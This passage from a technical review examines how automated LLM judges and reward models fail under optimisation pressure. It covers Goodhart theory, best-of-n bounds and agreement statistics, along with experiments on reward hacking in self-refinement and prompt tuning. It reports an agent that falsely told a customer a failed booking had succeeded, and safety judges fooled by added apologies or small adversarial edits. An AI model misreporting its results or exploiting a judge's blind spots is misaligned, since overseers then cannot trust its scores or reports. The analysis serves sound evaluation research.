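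| Same judge, new run and new passages | 1.96 | 4.13 |
| Second judge, bias correlation 0.5 | 1.52 | 3.21 |
| True quality | 1.09 | 2.29 |

The drop from 4.58 to 4.13 is sampling overfitting, and the much larger gap between 4.13 and 2.29 is judge overfitting. Testing with new runs and new examples under the same judge reveals only the sampling overfitting, and the result could be reassuring because 90% of the score remains.

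Averaging many runs of the judge during the search doesn't help much either. Removing the noise completely would raise the true quality of the top-scoring candidate of 1,000 from 2.29 to 2.42. A perfect judge would find a candidate with a quality of 3.24.

The second judge reveals half of the judge overfitting in this example. In general, the share it reveals is 1 minus the correlation between the two judges' biases, which the developer rarely knows. With scores of 4.13 and 3.21, true quality would be 3.21 if the biases were uncorrelated, 2.29 if their correlation were 0.5, and 1.07 if it were 0.7. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) warns that even a varied panel of judges can share a preference for verbosity or familiar phrasing, and that repeated optimisation against the same panel can expose their shared blind spots.

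### When more search does harm

In the example so far, more search always improves the winner, though by less than the score suggests. There are at least two ways more search can instead make the winner worse.

One is that the judge's error runs against quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the two are independent. If quality has variance *a*, the error has variance *b* and their covariance is *c*, the share of a very high score that reflects quality is

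(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

Suppose a judge strongly rewards vivid detail, and writers usually add detail at the expense of accuracy. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the share is −0.25, so each extra point of judge score comes with a quarter-point drop in quality. This can't happen if quality varies more than the error does, the case Majka and El-Mhamdi treat. A judge this bad should be easy to catch before the search, because its scores already correlate at −0.35 with quality among ordinary candidates.

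Rare, large errors are harder to catch. In the original example, suppose that one candidate in a thousand contains a phrase that makes the judge award 10 regardless of quality, and that the judge scores the others as before. If the search finds a candidate with this phrase, that candidate wins, but its expected quality is 0, the same as a random candidate's.

| Number of candidates | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
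|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one has the phrase | 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| Expected true quality of the winner | 1.08 | 1.60 | 0.84 | 0.02 |

Quality rises at first and then falls sharply. The correlation between judge score and quality over all candidates is still 0.69, barely below the 0.71 without the phrase. If the developer had checked the judge against experts on 200 random candidates, there would have been an 82% chance that no candidate in the sample contained the phrase.

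El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this problem by examining the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. In a normal distribution, which has thin tails, a value above 8 standard deviations is about 50 billion times rarer than one above 4. Under a power law, doubling the threshold might make a value only six times rarer.

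The effect of raising the selection threshold depends on how quality and the judge's error are distributed. When both are normal, the average quality of the selected candidates keeps rising. When quality lies between 0 and 1 and the error has an exponential distribution, whose tail is thicker than a normal one, average quality rises and then levels off. When quality lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, average quality rises and then falls back to the average for all candidates. This happens because only candidates with enormous errors can pass a threshold far above 1, and a bad candidate is almost as likely as a good one to have a large enough error.

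When quality and error both follow power laws, the highest scores mostly reflect whichever has the thicker tail. If that is quality, an exceptional score most likely belongs to an exceptional candidate, so the judge is very reliable among the highest scores.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective a search can safely be when errors are heavy-tailed. With a correlation of 0.9 between score and quality, selecting less than the top 49% might already do harm, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. In the example with normal errors, a correlation of only 0.71 was enough for the best of 1,000 to beat the best of 10. A judge's correlation with quality over ordinary candidates is therefore a poor guide to how selectively it can safely be used.

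Selection can also push quality below average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which worse candidates have more extreme errors, and the expected quality of the selected candidates falls without limit. When error depends on quality, thinner tails aren't always safer. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, quality falls towards its minimum faster when the error has a thinner tail.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, build on these results to argue for a limit on how hard developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. They consider harmful over-optimisation a plausible default, because human preferences have many aspects that a score leaves out. That claim goes further than the theorems, which cover particular families of distributions and don't establish which family is typical. Their argument that nobody can locate the turning point in advance is stronger,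 because that point depends on the true quality of candidates the search hasn't yet found.

### Four possible curves

A judge that rates from 1 to 5 cannot make an error of more than 4 points, so results about unlimited errors don't apply to it literally. What matters for such a judge is how good its top-rated candidates are. Khalaf and colleagues replace each score with its percentile *u*, which runs from 0 for the lowest-rated candidates to 1 for the highest. If *q*(*u*) is the average true quality at percentile *u*, the expected quality of the best of *n* is

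∫ *q*(*u*) *n* *u*<sup>*n*−1</sup> d*u*

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. As *n* grows, the weight *n* *u*<sup>*n*−1</sup> moves towards the top percentiles, so the result depends more and more on what the judge likes best. Khalaf and colleagues describe four possible curves:

| Among the lowest-rated, as the score rises | Among the top-rated, as the score rises | As the search grows |
|---|---|---|
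| quality rises | quality rises | quality keeps improving |
| quality rises | quality falls | quality improves, then declines |
| quality falls | quality rises | quality declines, then improves |
| quality falls | quality falls | quality declines from the start |

The second curve, which is the best known, fits a judge that can detect broken questions but scores good questions higher when they have more padding.

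Khalaf and colleagues state that these are the only possible curves for any bounded measure of quality, but this holds only if *q*(*u*) changes direction at most once. Suppose that quality is 1 for candidates between the 50th and 90th percentiles and for those in the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The expected quality is then 0.40 for a single candidate, 0.61 for the best of 3, 0.05 for the best of 50 and 0.63 for the best of 1,000. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also found a rise, a fall and a second rise in a numerical calculation with log-normal errors. A developer therefore can't be sure that a rise or fall in quality will continue in a longer search.

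### Experiments with reward models

Researchers first measured these curves with reward models. A reward model learns to score answers from pairs in which the better answer is labelled. It does the same job as an automated judge, but relies on these labelled preferences instead of a written rubric.

Gao and colleagues wanted to see how real quality changes as a system optimises against a reward model. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimised against the smaller models.

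To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original system's answers to the optimised system's answers, the same kind of quantity that InfoSynth uses for novelty. Writing *d* for its square root, they found that the gold score under best-of-*n* selection followed

*R*(*d*) = *d* (α − β*d*)

This curve rises, peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and then falls, while the smaller model's own score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula was *d* (α − β log *d*). Larger reward models had a smaller β in both cases, so the gold score declined less under optimisation.

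They attribute most of the decline to optimised answers becoming unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model might keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Independent normal errors can't explain the decline, because they reduce the gain from search without reversing it.

The experiment is weaker evidence about human opinion, because the gold standard was itself a model. It corresponds to the second judge in the earlier calculation, not to true quality. If it shared biases with the smaller models, people would have seen less improvement than the gold scores showed, and perhaps an earlier decline. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want.

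More recent work often has the same limitation. In their most realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues used a reward model trained on human preferences as the true measure. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to train reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and searched up to 8,192 answers per question. The best achievable gold score rose roughly in line with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of labelled comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log *M*) by only 40%. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to *M* or √*M*, but log *M* fits almost as well as √(log *M*).

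*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) avoids this limitation by using GSM8K mathematics problems, which have known answers. Under standard best-of-*n* selection, the accuracy of the chosen answers rose and then fell as the number of candidates increased. This shows that the decline can be a real loss of accuracy rather than a disagreement between two models, at least for reward models that choose among solutions to mathematics problems.

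### Weights, selection and prompts

Most of this work concerns training a model's weights or selecting among its outputs. Wahi asks how much of it carries over to prompts. The same fault in a judge can affect all three methods. If the judge rewards length, training can make the model wordier, selection can keep the wordier outputs, and a prompt optimiser can add an instruction to elaborate.

The methods differ in how far they can move the system from its original behaviour, which Wahi also measures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For best-of-*n* selection, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an upper bound of

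log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The bound follows from the percentile formula above. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of new to original probability. The winner's percentile *u* has density *n* *u*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, compared with 1 for an unselected candidate, so the divergence is the winner's average of log *n* + (*n* − 1) log *u*. The average of log *u* is −1/*n*, so this equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Ties between candidates can only make the divergence smaller. The bound is 1.40 for 10 candidates and 5.91 for 1,000.

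A bound on the divergence also limits how much the proxy gap can grow. Wahi shows that if the judge's errors all lie within a range of width *W*, a divergence of *D* can change the gap by at most *W*√(*D*/2). For the best of 2 candidates, the limit is 0.31 *W*. But the average error can never change by more than *W*, and the formula reaches *W* at about 20 candidates, so the guarantee is useful only for very small searches.

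The divergence also limits the benefit of selection. Aouad and colleagues prove that if quality is normal with standard deviation σ, selection with divergence *D* can raise expected quality by at most σ√(2*D*). In the first example, which selects the best of 1,000, the limit is 3.44. Selecting with a perfect judge would raise expected quality by 3.24, and selecting with the imperfect judge raised it by 2.29.

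Even a short prompt edit has no comparable bound. Best-of-*n* selection can only choose from what the original system writes. If one output in a million contains a phrase that raises the judge's score, the best of 1,000 will contain it at most about 0.1% of the time. A prompt optimiser can add "always use this phrase", and almost every output will contain it. The divergence is then close to log 1,000,000, or 13.8, and best-of-*n* selection would need more than two million candidates to reach the same value. Conversely, a page of new instructions may change almost nothing. Limiting the length of a prompt or the number of edits therefore does not limit how much the outputs change.

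The figures for 1,000 independent candidates may not apply directly to a prompt optimiser such as GEPA, because its edits build on one another and follow the judge's comments. A few dozen edits might find a bias in the judge, or an improvement, that thousands of random candidates would miss.

A system's distance from the original can be a misleading guide to the size of its proxy gap. In one of Wahi's examples, a system produces three worthless texts equally often. The judge gives the second a score of 1 and the others 0, so the proxy gap is 0.33. If the system is changed to produce the first text 70% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time, the divergence is large, at 0.28, but the gap falls to 0.15. If the share of the second text rises to 40% instead, the divergence is only 0.013, but the gap grows to 0.40.

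Wahi also calculates what happens when a system has five possible outputs and the judge makes different mistakes. If the judge overrates two rare outputs, best-of-*n* selection first raises true quality from 0.31 to 0.68 and then lowers it towards 0.10. A simple mathematical stand-in for a prompt, which can change the outputs only in a limited way, ends at 0.60. If the judge instead overrates the most common output, the same stand-in lowers quality to 0.04. A restricted method can therefore be safe with one judge and harmful with another. The stand-in has only one adjustable number, so the calculation proves that this can happen but doesn't show how real prompts behave.

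### A gap that does no harm

The proxy gap can be a misleading warning sign. Suppose that the judge's score is always the true quality plus 1.5. The candidates are still ranked correctly, so the search picks the same winner as it would with a perfect judge, and the gap is 1.5 both before and after the search. Wahi uses a constant error like this to show that an inaccurate judge need not reduce quality, however long the search runs.

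A judge can be overfitted even when its final scores match the experts'. Suppose a strict judge rates the original questions 2.0 and experts rate them 3.0. After the search, both give 3.0, so the judge's score has risen by a full point while the experts' score has not changed. To detect judge overfitting, a developer therefore needs the reference measure both before and after the search. Wahi cites a production prompt edit that raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. The edit counts as an exploit because a separate measure of the work's precision stayed the same.

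We can't work out from theory the size or direction of a real judge's errors on the texts that a search will find. The variances of 0.8 and 0.2 and the correlation of 0.5 were assumptions, and Wahi doesn't measure a correlation between real judges either. Even a careful measurement on ordinary texts might not hold for the winner of a long search, which could be unlike anything in the sample. The errors also don't have to raise the winner's score. If a judge underrates good questions because they are unconventional, the search will discard them, and the developer will see no inflated score to suggest a problem.

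## How reliable automated judges are, and at what

Theory doesn't determine how large a real judge's errors are, so researchers measure them. They usually have the judge rate texts that people have already rated, then compare the two sets of ratings. How reliable the judge appears depends heavily on the statistic used, the quality being rated and the kind of text.

### Agreement with people

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge and a human give the same verdict. It can be very misleading when most items pass. Suppose experts check 100 questions and find 92 sound and 8 flawed, and an automated judge gives these verdicts:

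| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 89 | 3 |
| Experts fail | 7 | 1 |

The judge agreed with the experts on 90 of the 100 questions, but it caught only one of the eight flawed ones. A judge that passed every question without reading it would have agreed with them on 92.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if both raters kept their pass rates but assigned verdicts at random. In the example, *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.92 × 0.96 + 0.08 × 0.04 = 0.886, so kappa is only 0.12. If the judge and the experts had each passed half the questions, kappa would have been 0.80 at the same 90% agreement.

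A judge can be right most of the time and still agree with the correct labels barely more than chance would predict. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that decide whether a customer-service agent completed its task. Only 10 of the 62 test cases were successes, so a rule that always answered "fail" was right 83.9% of the time, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0. The best language-model judge was right 77.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.09.

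Kappa can also be low for a good judge. When nearly every item falls into one category, *p*<sub>e</sub> is close to 1, and a few disagreements can push kappa to zero or below. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports a kappa of −0.11 for a criterion on which the ratings matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) therefore replaces kappa with PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which assume less chance agreement when verdicts are lopsided. For the 100 questions above they come to 0.80 and 0.89, which is high for a judge that missed seven of the eight flawed questions. Separate pass rates for sound and flawed questions, here 97% and 88%, are more informative, though eight flawed questions are too few to estimate the second rate well.

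The best-known agreement figure comes from a 2023 study, which reported that strong judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 newer judges on MT-Bench. Raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85%, but kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51.

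Norman and colleagues attribute the difference to chance agreement, but that can't fully explain it because their raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called a tie. If people chose the first answer, the second answer and a tie equally often, chance agreement would be one third, and a kappa of 0.51 would correspond to 67% raw agreement over all pairs. So much of the disagreement is probably about ties. This matters for a prompt search because many edits change quality only slightly, leaving the judge to compare nearly equal answers.

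On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, the same 21 judges had kappas from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, so a judge's rank on one test is a poor guide to its rank on another.

Agreement with humans also varies with what the judge assesses. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests coding agents for overstepping their limits, Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on file-reading violations and 0.37 on instruction violations. Its kappa was about zero on two other kinds of violation, but these were too rare for kappa to be very informative. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three judges assess replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their kappas with the human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 overall and from 0.34 to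 1.00 on single criteria.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 judges with human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, an annotator chose the better answer or called a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with people 68.8% of the time, compared with 66.0% for always giving the most common verdict. Gemini's verdicts do carry information, because it scored much higher than that baseline (49.4 against 28.3 out of 100) on a measure that gives rare verdicts the same weight as common ones. A majority vote among the five best judges was no better than Gemini alone.

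When a judge gives scores instead of verdicts, researchers often measure its agreement with humans using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the texts in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It ignores how strict the judge is overall. This suits a search, which only has to pick the better candidate, but not a pipeline that accepts every question scoring above 0.85. A judge's ranking can improve while its scores become less accurate, or the reverse. In a second test by Quinn and colleagues, on shopping tasks, a tuned judge ranked outcomes slightly better than a generic one (a correlation of 0.41 against 0.37), but its scores were further from the true values.

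### Repeats, swapped order and cycles

Test-retest reliability, which can be measured without human ratings, is how consistent a judge's verdicts are when it is given the same items again. Norman and colleagues found values above 0.95 for Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two of the judges most biased by the order of the answers. They ran every judge at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so high values were to be expected. Earlier studies they cite found that judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

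Another check is to swap the two answers and ask the judge again. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the verdict changes, and earlier studies found rates of 25% to 50%. Position bias is how far the first position's share of wins is from 50% when every pair is judged in both orders. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first on some pairs, and whichever comes second on equally many others, has zero position bias even though its flip rate may be high.

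A judge that compares pairs can also form a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, looked for cycles in four judges' comparisons of news summaries, using 30 articles with eight summaries each, or 56 possible triples of summaries per article. On coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% for random choices. Yet between a third and half of the articles had at least one cycle, and on fluency the share reached two thirds for one judge.

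Gupta and Kumar conclude that the low average hides widespread inconsistency. The two figures conflict less than that suggests, because with 56 triples per article, even a 0.8% rate means nearly one cycle for every two articles. The worst case is more worrying, because 17 of Mistral Small's 56 triples for one article were cycles, slightly more than random choices would produce.

The same study also tested how far a judge's score on a 1-to-5 scale narrows down the human score. It used half of the rated summaries to calculate a margin wide enough to contain the human score at least 90% of the time, then applied that margin to the other half. The resulting range covered about three of the five possible scores for relevance, but nearly all five for fluency and factual consistency, so on those two the judge's score barely narrowed down the human score at that level of confidence. The judges were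 small or older models, such as GPT-4o mini, and nearly all the summaries were fluent, which left little for a judge to detect.

Gupta and Kumar suggest that a wide range flags an article that is hard to judge, but this is doubtful. Each judge has a single margin per criterion, and the range narrows only where the end of the scale cuts it off, so a narrow range mostly means that the score was extreme. With a margin of 2, for example, a score of 3 gives a range of 1 to 5, and a score of 5 gives 3 to 5.

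### Position, length, style and family

Position bias varies widely between judges. In tests by Norman and colleagues, it was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time. The three judges in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) picked the first answer 61% to 66% of the time, and being first gave an answer an advantage of about half a point on a 10-point scale. Averaging over both orders reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The bias can arise in any search that compares pairs, including one where a judge picks which of two transcripts looks more real, but not when a judge rates one question at a time, as in the loop with the school gardens.

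Studies disagree on whether automated judges favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation (below 0.011) between the difference in length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges. Mikhailov and colleagues found that 10 of their 12 judges chose the longer answer more often than people did. Comparing judges with people is the better test of bias, because longer answers are sometimes better and a judge should then prefer them. A judge biased towards length could even show zero correlation if the shorter answers in the collection happened to be better.

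Researchers have measured the effect of style less. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, calls style perhaps the most underappreciated bias and warns that headings, lists and other formatting can dominate a verdict when the content stays the same, but gives no figure. Chehbouni and colleagues describe studies of judges that screen text for safety. In one, adding an apology could lead a judge to classify unsafe text as harmless. In another, small changes to harmful outputs made judges misclassify up to 100% of them. Those changes were deliberate attacks, but a prompt optimiser could find similar ones by trial and error.

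Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs or those of related models. Mikhailov and colleagues found it in 9 of the 12 pairings of a judge with a related model, mostly in verdicts on naturalness and overall quality. Chehbouni and colleagues point to a related problem, preference leakage, in which the judge is closely related to the model that produced another system's training data. In an item-writing loop where the writer and judge belong to the same family, self-preference distorts the search if some edits bring the text closer to the judge's own style than others do.

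A judge's comments can be convincing but wrong. In the *PRIMEAPE* tests, asking judges for reasons didn't consistently improve their agreement with people, and their reasons fitted their verdicts even when people disagreed with those verdicts. A reflective search can turn such a mistake into an instruction in the next prompt.

### Student work and fluent failures

Most tests of judges use text written by language models. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, tested whether judges do as well on text written by people. They collected 224 answers from high-school students to 14 exam problems and instructed a range of models to write another 224 in the style of students. Experts graded both sets in the same way, and then four judges graded them with the same step-by-step rubrics.

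| Judge | Exact score, model-written | Exact score, students | Off by 2 or more points, model-written | Off by 2 or more points, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% | 43.4% | 48.7% |

When a second person graded 50 of the students' answers, the score matched the first grader's 82% of the time and was never off by two points, so ambiguous rubrics don't explain the low figures for students. Many of Gemini's worst errors came from grading too leniently, for example by giving partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there or full credit for a proof with a gap.

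Mao and colleagues think that students' mistakes are less familiar to the judges. Model-written mistakes fell into tight clusters, and the students' next steps were much harder for a small language model to predict. Telling Gemini to verify each answer first raised its rate of large errors from 28.7% to 34.8%. After 72 badly misjudged answers were rewritten in a standard style, the scores for 89% of them were still off by at least two points. Another possible explanation is that some errors entered when software transcribed and corrected the students' handwritten answers, despite the team's checks.

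*RealMath-Eval* is mildly encouraging for loops in which models write the questions, since the judges did better on model-written text. But it also shows that an agreement figure measured on one kind of text can be far off for another. Gemini's rate of exact scores was 30 percentage points higher on the model-written set, even though both sets used the same problems and rubrics.

Judges can also accept an agent's confident claim of success when the task has failed. In the customer-service tests by Quinn and colleagues, a program inspected the final database to see whether the agent had completed its task. A judge with a generic rubric passed one agent that tried to book a flight, received the error "payment amount does not add up", and told the customer that the booking had succeeded.

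Quinn and colleagues used GEPA to rewrite the rubric, with the database results as labels. The new rubric included an instruction to look for specific evidence, such as tool calls without errors. False passes fell from 9 to 6 of the 52 failures, a drop of a third, although the paper describes it as roughly half. The overall improvement in agreement could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.248), and on the shopping tasks false passes fell only from 23 to 22 of 47.

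The judge, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B, passed only 2 of the 10 real successes with each rubric. With the generic rubric it also passed 17% of failures, so a pass was almost no evidence that the agent had done its job.

### Tuning the judge's own prompt

The gains from tuning a judge's prompt to human ratings have so far been mostly modest, and tuning often makes the judge worse.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares five ways of setting up a judge on four sets of expert-graded texts. The simplest gives the judge the whole rubric in one prompt. The others rewrite the rubric with a model, check each required element separately, split the rubric into weighted criteria, or tune the prompt with an optimiser from the DSPy software library. The table gives GPT-4.1's average error as a fraction of the grading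 scale.

| Texts | Whole rubric | Rewritten rubric | Separate elements | Weighted criteria | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.134 | 0.131 | – | 0.136 | 0.202 |
| Replies to harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.436 | – | 0.235 | 0.469 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.129 | 0.144 | – | 0.122 |
| Records of agents ordering DNA | 0.038 | 0.133 | 0.086 | – | 0.188 |

Across five judge models, the tuned prompt had a larger error than the plain rubric in 19 of 20 comparisons, though four of those differences were 0.003 or less. Dev and colleagues suspect overfitting, because they tuned the prompts on synthetic examples. One model wrote answers meant to deserve a given score, a second model confirmed the score, and an expert reviewed the labels. On the DNA task, four different judges had the same error, 0.188, after tuning, which suggests the tuned prompts made them give much the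 same scores whatever the record contained. The judges were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, their smaller versions and Claude 3.5 Haiku. These models are all old now, and newer ones may handle elaborate prompts better.

Real human labels avoid the problem with synthetic data, but they are scarce. For *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden had five experts rate 30 outputs of a research assistant used at AstraZeneca. They put labelled examples from 20 of these outputs into the judge's prompt and tested the judge on the other 10. Its agreement with the experts rose from 0.80 to 0.86, on a measure that gives half credit when two ratings are one step apart.

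That is a small amount of evidence. Ten outputs with four ratings each make 40 ratings, so the whole gain is equivalent to correcting about five one-step disagreements. The experts' majority vote contained no negative ratings for relevance or clarity, so the data couldn't show whether the judge would notice an irrelevant or confusing answer. The clarity criterion covered only presentation, so even an output that consisted entirely of a software error message counted as "clear".

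Larger samples don't guarantee a gain. In *When Gradients Collide*, Darshan and Divekar (2026) tuned a judge to score summaries on fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency, using 160 human-rated summaries for tuning and 480 for testing. They used TextGrad, which relies on written criticism much as ProTeGi does. The starting instruction was "Rate from 1 to 5", and in 6 of 10 set-ups no tuned prompt beat it. The largest gain in rank correlation was from 0.274 to 0.305, at the best of 12 steps and with a separate prompt for each criterion.

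Darshan and Divekar found two problems with tuning for several criteria. When one model criticised the prompt on all four criteria at once, its advice became generic, and another model's average rating of how specific the advice was fell from 9.0 to 3.7 out of 10. The editing model followed the vague advice about as faithfully as the specific advice. The criteria also interfered with one another. Combining the best separately tuned instructions in a single prompt lowered the correlation from 0.305 to 0.220, below that of the untuned prompt. Many rubrics for evaluation items ask one judge to score clarity, relevance and correctness together, so the same interference could affect them.

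A tuned judge can also overfit to earlier cases. Kleinkop and colleagues fed judges streams of 500 turns from shopping conversations and periodically retuned the prompts on the human ratings seen so far. Partway through, they abruptly changed the mix of high-rated and low-rated cases. In the streams that began with mostly low ratings, one method had cut GPT-5.4 nano's error by 58% before the change. Immediately afterwards, the tuned judge's error was 12% larger than the untuned judge's, but by the end of the stream it was 25% smaller. All the methods they tested beat the untuned judge again by the end, but most by less than before the change. Kleinkop and colleagues supplied human ratings immediately after every turn, so a real developer's judge would probably recover more slowly.

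### The case for using judges anyway

Chehbouni and colleagues doubt the human ratings behind many validation studies. They cite evidence that the correlation between human and judge ratings can look artificially high when the human raters are very uncertain. They also cite evidence that judges apply criteria other than the stated ones and confuse one quality with another, such as fluency with relevance. The low cost of judges doesn't reassure them, because researchers once praised the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk as cheap and scalable, and later found that the quality of its data had declined.

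The strongest reply is that the realistic alternative to an automated judge may be a less accurate human rater. In the RAND study, three people without writing expertise had an average error of 0.159 on the school essays, compared with 0.134 for GPT-4.1 with the plain rubric. Dev and colleagues estimate that the judge cost less than a thousandth as much as the human raters. Three people are too few to settle this, and a careful developer would want experts. But many projects can't afford experts, and Chehbouni and colleagues themselves accept that judges are generally cheaper and could spare people from labelling traumatic material.

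Automated judges are the only scalable option inside a search loop, but cost is a poor reason to accept their scores as proof that the loop worked. The annotators for *PRIMEAPE* took 12 minutes per pair and earned $25 an hour on average, so its 2,205 pairs represent about 440 hours of work and $11,000 in pay. Many organisations could afford that once, to test a judge or the final result of a search. At the same rate, the 4,000 questions from the 200-prompt search described earlier would take 800 hours, and few developers would pay for that for every search.

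Even a careful comparison with experts measures agreement on ordinary outputs, but a prompt optimiser produces unusual ones. Norman, Mikhailov, Mao and their colleagues all used fixed collections of answers that had not been written to score well with the judge under test.

Suppose a judge is right about 95% of questions without invented statistics but only 40% of questions with them, because it treats the statistics as a sign of authority. If 2% of ordinary questions contain invented statistics, the judge will match experts on 94% of ordinary questions. If a search then exploits the judge's preference, as in the school gardens example, and puts invented statistics into 90% of its questions, the judge will be right about fewer than half of the questions the search produces.

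## Experiments that optimise against one judge and score with another

A more direct way to look for judge overfitting is to use a search to raise one judge's scores, then have a second judge or a group of people score the same outputs. If the gain is specific to the first judge, it should shrink or vanish in the second set of scores.

### Essays refined for a model judge

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration with human scorers. It started from 23 college application essays. A language model acting as judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric and suggested improvements, the same model acting as author rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times. Annotators with a background in the humanities then scored every version with the same rubric. Three annotators scored each version, and none saw two versions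 from the same sequence of rewrites.

With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation improved by both measures. The human scores for depth, detail and style stopped improving after the first round or fell towards the end. GPT-4's scores were also too high, but the human scores rose in the later rounds.

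In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the inflated scores seem to have come mostly from the earlier drafts and feedback that the author and the judge both saw. When GPT-3.5 scored the essays again without that history, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge saw different amounts of the history. Pan and colleagues had suspected a broader cause, that a model playing both roles is susceptible to the same shortcuts in each.

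In a typical prompt search, the judge scores each output fresh, which is closer to the condition where the gap disappeared. But the essay loop accepted every rewrite instead of choosing among candidates, so it applied little selection pressure towards high judge scores.

### Legal answers under two judges

Elganayni, Chen and colleagues optimised prompts more heavily in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*. They used the 2,841 open-ended questions in the LEXam collection, which come from Swiss law examinations and are in German and English. They used 60 questions to find faults in each prompt, 240 to choose between prompts, and the other 2,541 for the final test. Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-235B, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B answered the questions.

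Two judges scored the answers from 0 to 100 under identical instructions. With LEXam's original prompt, Qwen3-32B's average scores were 1 to 6 points higher than DeepSeek-V3's, so the study calls Qwen3-32B lenient and DeepSeek-V3 strict. For each answering model, ProTeGi, which rewrites a prompt in response to written criticism, ran separately with each judge for six rounds. Both judges then scored every final prompt. The table gives the gains over LEXam's prompt, in points.

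| Answering model | Tuned to lenient judge, scored by lenient | Tuned to lenient judge, scored by strict | Tuned to strict judge, scored by lenient | Tuned to strict judge, scored by strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 5.45 | 7.17 | 2.31 | 3.40 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 6.51 | 3.92 | 3.21 | 4.72 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.20 | 3.50 | 1.00 | 2.79 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.74 | 12.06 | 5.77 | 5.97 |

Prompts gained 2.79 to 6.74 points when the same judge guided the search and did the final scoring. Prompts tuned to the lenient judge gained 3.50 to 12.06 points under the strict one, and prompts tuned to the strict judge gained 1.00 to 5.77 points under the lenient one. Every gain was positive, so any overfitting to a single judge was only partial. On average, prompts tuned to the strict judge kept 73% of their gain when the lenient judge scored them.

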